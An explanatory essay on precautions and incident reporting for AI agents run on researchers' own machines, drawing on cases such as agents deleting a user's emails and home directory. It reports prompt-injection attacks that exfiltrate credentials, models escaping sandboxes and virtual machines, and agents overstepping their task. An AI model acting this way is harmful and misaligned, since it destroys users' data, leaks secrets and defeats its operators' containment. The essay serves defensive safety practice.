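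Some accidental failures could also be exploited by attackers. If an attacker could make an agent drop a safety rule by deliberately filling its context window, a report of the agent forgetting a rule by accident might suggest the attack. The researcher could then warn users about the danger straight away and give the method only to the developers, as Radcliffe first tried to do with his pump. Work to adapt the rules has begun. In January 2026, for example, the bug-bounty company HackerOne introduced a voluntary framework for good-faith AI research (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

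## Precautions on a researcher's own machine

Some people run AI agents without isolating them the way malware researchers isolate malicious programs. The LessWrong post *--dangerously-skip-permissions* criticises safety-focused people who let coding agents run unrestricted, calling this "a bad standard to have". Most of the post answers three excuses for the practice.

### Three excuses and a remedy

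Some people say that agents aren't dangerous yet. The writer finds this reasonable, since many people were using coding agents without a catastrophe, but worries about habits. If models get slightly better every two months and people never change how they use them, the risk can grow a lot before anyone notices. Someone who can live with a small chance of losing all their files may carry on, but should say explicitly that they accept this risk.

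Anyone who weighs the benefits of agents against the risks each time will probably keep granting them more access, because the benefits are easy to count and the risks are invisible. Some people say that the benefits outweigh the risks, and the writer expects agents to become even more useful.

The last excuse draws on a view associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that the real danger will come with a sudden jump to a far stronger AI. In a simple version of this view, the permissions on a laptop never matter, because today's models are too weak to cause a catastrophe and a model strong enough to cause one would escape any containment. The writer admits that this is something of a strawman, and doesn't believe that MIRI favours unsupervised agents. The writer replies that agents can run malicious code, steal information or acquire money long before that point, and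 that these smaller risks still deserve precautions, just as people should clear asbestos from their roofs even if a nuclear power threatens their country.

The writer recommends deciding in advance which losses are acceptable, setting hard limits on the damage an agent can do, and then working as freely as possible within those limits. This is good advice for the researcher's own files, but a researcher can't accept losses on behalf of outsiders.

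The writer recommends no particular tools, but several commenters did. One runs the agent without permission prompts in a container that holds only what the agent needs. The commenter who complained about constant permission requests suggested having a second agent handle them, which is roughly how Anthropic's auto mode works. A third would not trust even a virtual machine on a computer they depended on, because they thought coding agents were already nearly as good as human experts at finding security holes. They preferred a machine the owner doesn't care about, with tight control over what personal information goes on it.

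### Willison's talk and Shumer's Mac

In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison (2025) told a meeting of Claude Code users that they should always skip permission prompts and also that they should never skip them. The audience cheered only the advice to skip them. To support that advice, he described three side projects he had finished in 48 hours. For one, Claude Code spent 40 minutes getting a text-recognition model to run on unfamiliar hardware while he had breakfast, with three further prompts from him.

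His argument against was the risk of prompt injection. He showed an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in which a web page contains instructions for the agent to help with "debugging" by finding GitHub access keys and sending them to an outside server. Willison doesn't rely on a second AI to spot such attacks, because it will sometimes miss one. He recommends a sandbox, preferably on someone else's computer, and ran the breakfast project in a fresh container. His advice is much the same as the LessWrong writer's.

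Nine months later, on 10 July 2026, Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory while using OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*. Shumer is an investor and the founder of an AI start-up, not a safety researcher. During a cleanup task, a sub-agent that was reviewing the work made a mistake about the value of `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory. The sub-agent then ran a command that began deleting the directory's contents, and Shumer stopped it partway through.

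Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, reports that Shumer acknowledged using full-access mode, and that the command erases files permanently instead of moving them to the Trash. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said such deletions were most common when users had turned on full access and had neither a sandbox nor the automatic reviewer (quoted in Willison, 2026). He explained that the model tried to make `$HOME` point to a temporary folder, but made a mistake and deleted the real home folder.

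OpenAI knew of only a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had deleted user files, but its safety report had described the model's tendency to assume that anything not explicitly forbidden is allowed. Instructions to be especially persistent make the problem worse, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. Shlegeris's standing instructions were of this kind, since they told his agent to continue without asking.

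### Where the agent runs

A virtual machine would very probably have saved Shumer's files, because an agent inside one can access only the folders the user has shared. Anthropic's desktop assistant Cowork uses this design. A separate user account on the same computer is easier to set up, though Alpert points out that nearly everyone does all their work under one account.

Virtual machines are much less reliable against an agent that tries to get out. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a security researcher who found that GPT-5.6-Cyber got out often enough to remove "all doubt" that an ordinary virtual machine cannot contain such a model. Even giving the machine a display adds weaknesses to exploit. So the LessWrong commenter's distrust was justified, at least for models with strong hacking skills. A home user's agent would normally have no reason to attack its sandbox,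 but *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Anthropic's models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

A separate physical computer with nothing important on it is a stronger barrier, but it protects only data that the agent can't reach from it. Yue's Mac mini didn't protect her inbox, because the computer was logged in to it.

### Accounts and credentials

Alpert notes that there is no good way to give an agent access to everything on a laptop except the password manager, the bank and any stray keys. It is easier to start with no access and add what the task needs. For email, the operator can forward selected messages to the agent's own mailbox or give the agent read-only access to the real one. Read-only access would have been enough for Yue, who had asked only for suggestions about what to delete.

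In *My Paranoid Coding Machine Setup*, Long (2026), a programmer who posts on LessWrong, describes a thorough home setup. Long turns off all permission prompts but runs Claude inside a virtual machine, under an account without administrator rights. Jobs that need the graphics processor run in a separate container, whose storage key gives access to only one collection of files. Long worries less about Claude doing harm on purpose than about a mistyped deletion command or an infected software package. The worst outcome would be an attacker getting from the agent into Long's own account and stealing the contents of the password manager.

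The agents still need internet access and keys for services such as GitHub, so the arrangement does not rule out data theft. For Cowork, Anthropic keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a temporary credential with fewer permissions. In an internal test, a colleague posing as an attacker persuaded an Anthropic employee to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included ordinary set-up steps and an instruction to read a file of cloud passwords and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, Claude had little reason to find it suspicious, and only blocking the file or the connection would have helped.

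A list of approved internet addresses can also allow more than the operator expects. Cowork's list had to include Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher found that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to those servers under the attacker's account. The sandbox allowed the upload, as designed, because the servers were on the list. An email assistant that is allowed to contact Gmail has the same weakness, since anyone can receive a message there.

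### Backups and undo

Ticong reports that Joey Kudish, a developer, also lost files when a GPT-5.6 sub-agent received a wrong path, but recovered them from backups. Backups have to be somewhere the agent can't write to. Another disk in the same computer may not be safe, since *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* describes a user losing about 240 GB from a second drive.

Backups are probably the easiest precaution on this list, and they can restore deleted files whatever caused the deletion. They can't undo a disclosure or take back an email that a stranger has already read.

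### Limits in software and limits in words

Yue told the agent to wait for approval and removed "be proactive" instructions, but both measures changed only the text that the model received. Anthropic makes the general point that instructions and training affect what a model tends to do, while the environment determines what it can do.

Even good training doesn't stop every prompt injection. In one test, single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time, but attackers who could adapt and try 100 times succeeded in 5–6% of cases. An agent that reads email is exposed to repeated attempts, because anyone who knows the address can send 100 messages.

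A small program between the agent and the mailbox could enforce a limit by blocking any deletion the operator hasn't approved. The limit would still apply after compaction because it wouldn't depend on an instruction staying in the model's context. Cowork has a similar option for folders that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them. OpenAI added a limit of this kind after the July accidents. Codex now checks the target of a deletion before carrying it out, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026).

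Such limits can also save time. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that allows changes only in the project folder and blocks the network by default, permission prompts fell by 84%.

Software that restricts an agent can itself have bugs. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a downloaded project could run an attacker's commands before the user answered. Anthropic found that standard isolation tools held up well and that the failures were in the parts it had written itself. This suggests a risk for researchers who write their own harness, as Shlegeris did. Buying a product doesn't fully solve the problem either. Willison (2026) complains that sandbox makers rarely document their products thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

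### Stop controls and caps

A stop control should work without the model's cooperation and from wherever the operator is. Yue would have benefited from being able to use her phone to cut off the agent's access to Gmail. Shutting down the virtual machine or unplugging the computer also works if someone is nearby.

Spending and time caps limit how much a forgotten agent can do. Long restricts the credit on each key "because Claude doesn't understand the value of money". But these caps mainly protect the operator. The agent "Tenner" had little money, a metered model budget and a deadline, and it still emailed Schneier. A daily limit on messages to new recipients would protect strangers better.

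A badly chosen time limit can even do harm, as the 15-second limit in Shlegeris's script probably did.

### Trials before real data, and review of messages

Yue first tried her agent on a small inbox, but a trial has to reproduce the conditions that could cause a failure. For an email agent, that means a mock mailbox as large as the real one and a session long enough to trigger compaction several times. The operator should also check how the agent responds when they object halfway through. The trial needs repeating after a major update to the model or harness.

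Anthropic recommends trying unfamiliar tools on fake data because the company that runs an online tool can change it after the user has approved it. An agent's memory also needs caution, because a malicious instruction saved there will come back every time the agent starts. Restoring a clean copy of the memory files after each trial removes the instruction.

Reviewing an agent's messages to strangers before they are sent is the only precaution here meant mainly to protect outsiders. In the simplest version, the agent can write drafts but cannot send them.

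### The precautions applied to three cases

The table estimates what each precaution would have done in the Shlegeris, Yue and AI Village cases. A question mark means the answer depends on facts that nobody has established.

| Case | Separate machine or VM | Separate accounts | Narrow credentials | Backups and undo | Enforced limits | Outside stop control | Caps on money, time and volume | Larger trials | Message review |
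|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris | No effect | Prevented | Prevented | Reduced | Prevented | No effect | No effect | Prevented? | No effect |
| Yue | No effect | Prevented | Prevented | Reduced | Prevented | Reduced | Reduced? | Prevented? | No effect |
| AI Village | No effect | No effect | Reduced | No effect | Reduced | No effect | Reduced | Reduced? | Reduced |

Running the agent on a separate machine, probably the most common advice, would not have helped Yue, AI Village or Shlegeris. Yue and AI Village already did this, and the harm came through accounts the agents were meant to use. Shlegeris wanted his agent to log in to his desktop, so he would have had to give a virtual machine the key too. Shumer's case is different because the agent destroyed files on the computer it was running on.

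Narrow credentials help in every row of the table. An account without administrator rights on Shlegeris's desktop would have let the agent log in but not complete the upgrade. Such an account counts as both a separate account and a narrow credential. For AI Village, an account that couldn't send email would have reduced the harm but perhaps not prevented it, since an agent with a browser can sign up for another account.

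The entries for larger trials are the least certain. Yue would have seen the problem in a full-sized trial if compaction caused the deletions, but perhaps not if the cause was a leftover instruction in a file that the trial did not include. Shlegeris would have needed a disposable copy of his desktop and perhaps many runs. AI Village could have used volunteers as recipients, which would have exposed the false claims but not how angry strangers would be.

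Message review gets only a "reduced" rating because a reviewer might have approved the email to Pike. Staff at AI Village presumably could have shut the agents down at any time, but they didn't yet see a reason to.

### What the precautions cost

Long improved the home set-up gradually and still had crashes in the virtual machine. The agents also couldn't use the graphics processor directly, because that would have stopped anyone from using the computer normally. Few people will do this much work to try out an email assistant for an evening. Backups and a read-only connection take far less effort and would have dealt with most of the danger in Yue's case.

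People may also drop precautions that get in their way. The Windows user who lost 240 GB had turned on full access because the agent couldn't create files in its sandbox without running Python scripts. The first version of Anthropic's Cowork ran the whole assistant inside a virtual machine, so the assistant became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the part that talks to the user outside the virtual machine. Isolation also hid Cowork's activity from the security software that companies use to monitor their computers.

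For safety researchers in particular, using invented data makes the observations less realistic. An invented mailbox lacks the odd threads and half-finished arguments of a real one. A model may also recognise that the mailbox is fake, since Anthropic has seen one work out which test it was taking. That could make the agent more careful than usual or, as in Anthropic's hacking tests, more reckless.

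For testing whether an agent deletes things without permission, a copy of the researcher's real mailbox on an isolated machine is a reasonable compromise. The copy is as large and disorganized as the original, and a mistake destroys only the copy. But it still contains other people's messages, and if the model runs on a company's servers, the text of those messages goes to that company. A researcher could avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own hardware, but they would then be testing a different and often weaker model.

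### Policies at safety organisations

No AI safety organisation appears to have published a policy on agents that staff run on their own machines, although some may well have internal rules. AI Village's approval rule is public, but it covers the project's own agents, and Anthropic's account of containment concerns its products. Anthropic does say in that account that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier. *--dangerously-skip-permissions* warns about this gradual change in habits, though Anthropic made the change openly and added safeguards along the way.

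An employer has good reason to set rules even for personal machines. A researcher's laptop may hold colleagues' messages, unpublished results and keys to shared systems, and the researcher can't decide for everyone else to put these at risk.

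## What to report, and to whom

An employer that sets rules for agents on its researchers' own machines also has to decide what the researchers should do after an accident. At present, researchers mostly decide this for themselves. Shlegeris and Yue both posted about their accidents on X, journalists reported them, and other people entered Yue's accident in databases.

### How accounts spread now

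A day after Yue's post, *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) gave compaction as the cause and put the loss at more than 200 emails, a number Yue had not given. According to the OECD monitor's automatic classification, the agent ignored "a critical safety rule", a description that would be misleading if the harness had already dropped the rule. The AI Incident Database lists email account holders in general among those harmed, although the one article it cites is about Yue. These accounts are worded more confidently than Yue's posts, but none appears to rest on better evidence.

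Researchers can also report a failure privately to the company that made the product. Shayne Longpre, a PhD student at MIT who studies how people report flaws in AI, doubts that either private or public reporting works well. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), he complains that people either email flaws to developers and hear nothing more, or publicise them on social media to shame the developers, and neither approach ensures that anyone fixes the problem.

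A third option is to submit a "variant" to the AI Incident Database, which is an incident with the same causes, harms and AI system as one already listed. The database accepts variants without a published report elsewhere, so another OpenClaw user whose agent deleted email after compaction could submit the case directly.

### The reaction to Yue

Yue's post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Ahmed, who wrote that Yue had become the most talked-about person at Meta for "being caught out", although Yue had disclosed the incident herself. If she had restored her email and said nothing, the public would probably never have heard about it.

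Much of the coverage questioned her competence. Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* found it "not exactly reassuring" that someone in her job was making beginner's mistakes. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety* called her "supposedly the person" at Meta working to stop powerful AI tools from going rogue. Krebs on Security saw nothing wrong with "a little schadenfreude". Elon Musk responded with a post about people who give OpenClaw root access (full control of a computer), according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

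She also received some credit. Ahmed called her account "an honest post on X". Kate Crawford exaggerated the damage at a conference, but she also argued there that if Meta's head of AI safety was having problems, everyone should ask how thoroughly companies test these systems.

The critics had a point, since a safety director might be expected to know that an instruction in a chat is a weak safeguard. But researchers who keep quiet about the same kind of accident avoid this ridicule, so mocking Yue probably discourages others from reporting theirs. Yue and Shlegeris both told their stories partly as jokes, which may have made the stories less embarrassing to tell.

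### No-blame reporting in aviation

Pilots had similar reasons to keep quiet about mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

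The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but many pilots did not want to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. People who work in aviation can send its Aviation Safety Reporting System an account of a mistake or near miss. Experienced analysts read the report and sometimes call the person for details. They then remove anything that could identify the person and add the report to a public database. The FAA does not use these reports to punish people, and it normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

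A similar system for AI agents would need a recipient that researchers trust, which rules out their employers and the companies that sell agents. METR is one candidate, since companies have already shared two cases with it anonymously. The recipient would need staff who can read an agent's log, and contacts at the companies that could fix the problem.

A reporting system would also have to give researchers some protection. The FAA can waive penalties that it would otherwise impose, but regulators are unlikely to punish a researcher whose agent deletes the researcher's own email. Researchers have more reason to fear ridicule and their employer's reaction. A neutral body could protect them from ridicule by withholding their names, but only the employer could promise not to punish honest mistakes that staff report promptly.

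Anonymity would be harder to achieve than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but very few people direct safety research at a large AI company and run OpenClaw at home. The published version might have to describe the person only as someone who "works for an AI developer", so readers would know less about possible conflicts of interest.

Readers could tell Yue about OpenClaw's built-in response to "stop" because she had posted publicly under her own name. A confidential system would lose that advantage, so it would be most useful for people who would otherwise say nothing. Voluntary reports would still not show how often failures happen, as NASA warns about its own database.

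### What a useful report contains

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems. The form has fields for the system, the time, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it and which of the company's policies it violates. For flaws in a system's output, the paper also recommends stating how often they appear in response to relevant prompts.

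A report of an accident on a personal machine needs more information, because the operator's files and settings may have contributed to the accident. The table lists what a reader would need and shows which items appear in Yue's public account, based on the posts quoted by Windows Central and the screenshots.

| Item | Why readers need it | Yue's account |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Failure rates differ greatly between models | Missing |
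| Harness and settings | They determine what the agent can do without approval | OpenClaw, with no version or settings |
| Exact instructions | Readers can check whether the agent broke a rule | Given for her personal inbox only |
| Memory and instruction files | They can change the agent's behaviour without a new request | She describes deleting "be proactive" passages but doesn't show the files |
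| Full log | Other people can test the diagnosis | Screenshots of one part |
| Earlier uneventful runs | They provide a denominator | "Weeks" on a toy inbox |
| What the operator did | It separates the agent's failure from poor supervision | Clear and detailed |
| Damage | Readers can judge how serious the failure was | No count, and nothing about recovery |
| Effects on outsiders | They may need to protect themselves | Missing |
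| Employer and interests | Readers can allow for bias | Employer well known, interests not discussed |

Yue's account is strongest on what she saw and did herself. Most of the missing information was probably on her Mac mini, and she could have added the model's name in seconds. The text that the harness kept after compaction would have been the most useful addition.

The number of earlier runs also matters. If this was the agent's first attempt on a full-sized inbox, one failure in one attempt gives a 95% interval for its failure rate of 2.5% to 100%, which rules out only very low rates.

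Researchers could estimate the rate of serious failures much better if they agreed before each trial to report its outcome. Suppose 100 people each ran an email agent for 30 days and all of them reported. Three serious failures in those 3,000 days would give a rate of 0.1% per day, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.02% to 0.3%.

Someone who has just lost their files may not want to fill in a report with ten fields. The urgent step is to stop the agent and copy its log, settings and memory files before using it again. The researcher can write the rest of the report later. Even asking the agent for an explanation before copying the files can change the evidence, because it may edit its memory files in response.

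### Full logs and other people's privacy

A complete log of an email agent's session contains the messages the agent read. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester quoted by Krebs on Security, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed to the internet and warned that an attacker could use one to download months of private messages and attachments. A researcher who published an unedited log would expose the same kind of material.

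Shlegeris only had to black out a few details, because his agent mostly ran system commands. Yue would have had to remove much more, but readers could test her explanation without seeing anyone's email. She could have published the instructions, commands, times and compaction summaries, and replaced each message with a label such as "email from person A, 340 words". Including the lengths would show how quickly the context window filled up.

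This does not work for prompt injection, where the text of a message is the main evidence. The researcher could show that message only to the developers, or publish only the malicious passage. Using an online language model to redact the log would be risky, since that would send everyone's messages to a company again and the model might miss some names.

A researcher can also keep the full log private and let one trusted colleague check the public version against it. If the researcher publishes a cryptographic hash of the full log, a short code calculated from the file, the colleague can later confirm that nobody has altered the log since the hash was published. Often the best solution is to reproduce the failure with an invented mailbox and publish that log in full, although a rare failure may not happen again.

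Preserving evidence is harder to reconcile with protecting privacy when an agent reaches data that the researcher was never supposed to have. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) say that if researchers testing a company's AI system find a flaw that exposes other people's data, they should stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies of the data. That protects the people concerned but can destroy evidence needed later. Anthropic, for example, needed its old transcripts to correct its account of the break-ins. A reasonable compromise is to delete the exposed data but keep the commands the agent used to reach it, and to ask the data's owner before keeping anything more.

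### Longpre's proposals and what companies have adopted

The 2024 paper is mainly about researchers who deliberately try to make AI systems misbehave. AI companies' terms of service prohibited much of this work, and the companies could close a researcher's account without explanation. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. They also found little agreement among researchers about whether to warn a company before publishing, and some researchers shared findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had chosen to do such research, so it can't show how many others the rules deterred.

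Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises. A *legal safe harbour* is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. A *technical safe harbour* is a promise to make every reasonable effort not to penalise those researchers' accounts, and to restore any that the company closes by mistake. In return, researchers would stay within the agreed scope, avoid harming users and keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues also argued that a company should not be the only judge of good faith.

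Neither promise would have made much difference to Yue or Shlegeris, who were using agents for ordinary tasks. The promises would matter more to someone who wanted to investigate such an accident afterwards. A researcher who sends hundreds of malicious emails to their own test mailbox may look like an attacker to the company that runs the model.

The 2025 proposal, from 34 authors, is more relevant to accidents at home because it covers where reports should go. The same flaw often affects several companies' systems, and a single product may depend on several companies. The proposal therefore includes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to everyone who might need to act on it, and eventually to the public. Yue could have sent the center one report without first working out whether OpenClaw or the model was at fault. Under the proposal, companies would also accept anonymous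 reports and discuss possible fixes with the people who send them. In April 2025 the team was planning a prototype website and talking to partners about piloting the center.

Companies have adopted parts of this:

- OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 paper, though its exact scope remained unclear. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered outside testers comprehensive protection.
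- The framework that HackerOne (2026) introduced is a safe harbour that its client companies can adopt. They promise not to take legal action against good-faith AI research, to relax some terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them.
- In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) began paying for reports of safety problems that don't count as conventional security flaws, including harmful actions by its agents.

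OpenAI's programme is the closest to what an informal self-experimenter needs, but it suits repeatable flaws better than accidents. A prompt injection must work at least half the time to qualify, so an attack that succeeds in 5% of attempts would not qualify, even though an attacker could send more emails. Reports of other harmful actions have no such threshold but must show "plausible and material harm". Matt Shumer was using OpenAI's Codex when his files were deleted, and that loss might well have met this condition.

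HackerOne's safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. The maker of a model can't give a researcher's agent permission to enter someone else's account.

Anthropic's disclosure policy, as Johnson described it in January 2026, covers people who test systems for the "sole purpose" of finding a vulnerability. This condition, like the Justice Department's similar one, would probably exclude most informal self-experimenters. In the policy, Anthropic asks researchers to notify it before revealing a flaw, but says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

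### Legal duties to report

No AI incident-reporting law in California, New York or the EU appears to require a private individual to report an accident like Yue's. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after a loss of control, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer, so a deleted inbox is far too minor to qualify.

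Members of the public may also report such incidents, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a confidential reporting portal. The state must review developers' reports but only "may review" those from the public. Reports are exempt from California's public records law, so filing one would do little to warn other operators. From 2027, the state will publish annual summaries without names.

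A frontier developer may not retaliate against its researchers for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that outside evaluation providers don't have this protection.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is similar but gives frontier developers 72 hours to report. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

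The EU's AI Act also puts its main reporting duties on companies that provide high-risk systems or the most powerful general-purpose models. Organisations that use high-risk systems have some duties too, but an email assistant would not normally count as high-risk, and the Act exempts purely personal use. Data protection law is more likely to matter. If an agent on a researcher's laptop leaks personal data held for work, the employer may have to notify a European regulator within 72 hours. So a researcher should tell their employer about a leak promptly, even if they never make it public.

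### Discretion, a voluntary code or prior review

Since the law doesn't cover individuals, safety researchers could continue to decide for themselves whether to run an agent and whether to report its failures. This adds no burden, and it led to both Shlegeris's log and Yue's posts. But the researcher making these decisions benefits from the trial and would be embarrassed by reporting a failure, and outsiders have no say.

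A voluntary code could set out basic precautions and what a good report should contain. Its obvious weakness is that careless people might not follow it. Coordinated disclosure is largely voluntary too, but bug bounties encourage it. Employers and funders could similarly encourage a code for agents, for example by asking staff and grant recipients to follow it. Forums such as LessWrong could ask people who post about accidents to include the model, settings and log.

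Prior review would give someone else a chance to stop a bad plan, but formal review has a mixed record. The University of Minnesota's ethics board found no human subjects in the Linux experiment, and professional testers at AISI and Anthropic still reached outsiders. Review can also be so slow that the model or harness changes before a committee approves the trial.

Reviewing every trial would be excessive, because a safety researcher would need a committee's approval to install an email assistant that their neighbour can install without asking anyone. If only people who planned to publish needed approval, some would avoid review by not publishing, and everyone else would lose the evidence.

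### A graded rule

A compromise would be to make the requirements depend on what the agent can access. The version below is a proposal that no organisation appears to have tried.

| What the agent can do | Before the trial | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reach only the researcher's own data | Make a backup | Report it if other people could learn from it |
| Read or change other people's data | Limit deletion and sharing in software, and show a colleague the plan | Tell anyone whose data leaked, and write a full report |
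| Contact strangers or act on other people's systems | Have someone else approve the plan and any messages to strangers | Stop the agent, tell everyone affected and publish a report |

The rule would give researchers a reason to limit an agent's access. An agent that can send email from a real inbox would need outside approval, but a colleague's opinion would be enough for one that can only read the inbox and suggest deletions, which was all Yue needed.

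Taken literally, the last row covers almost any coding agent with open internet access, because the agent could sign up for webmail and write to someone. Requiring approval for all of these agents would be unworkable, and people would ignore the rule. It would be more practical to apply the row only if the agent has an account that can send messages, credentials for other people's systems, or a task that gives it a reason to contact people. That would leave a small risk that other agents contact strangers unexpectedly.

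The rule may also be too weak. Nobody would enforce it on a private laptop, and a colleague may overlook the same problems as the researcher, as the AI Village case suggests.

Researchers can also be wrong about what their agent can reach, as Anthropic's testers were about internet access. The operator should therefore check what the agent could do with every account and key on the computer, including those the task doesn't need.

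A safety organisation could try the rule for six months and record how many trials fell into each row, how long approval took and what went wrong. A fall in reported accidents could mean that staff were having fewer accidents or hiding more of them. An anonymous survey at the end might help to show which.
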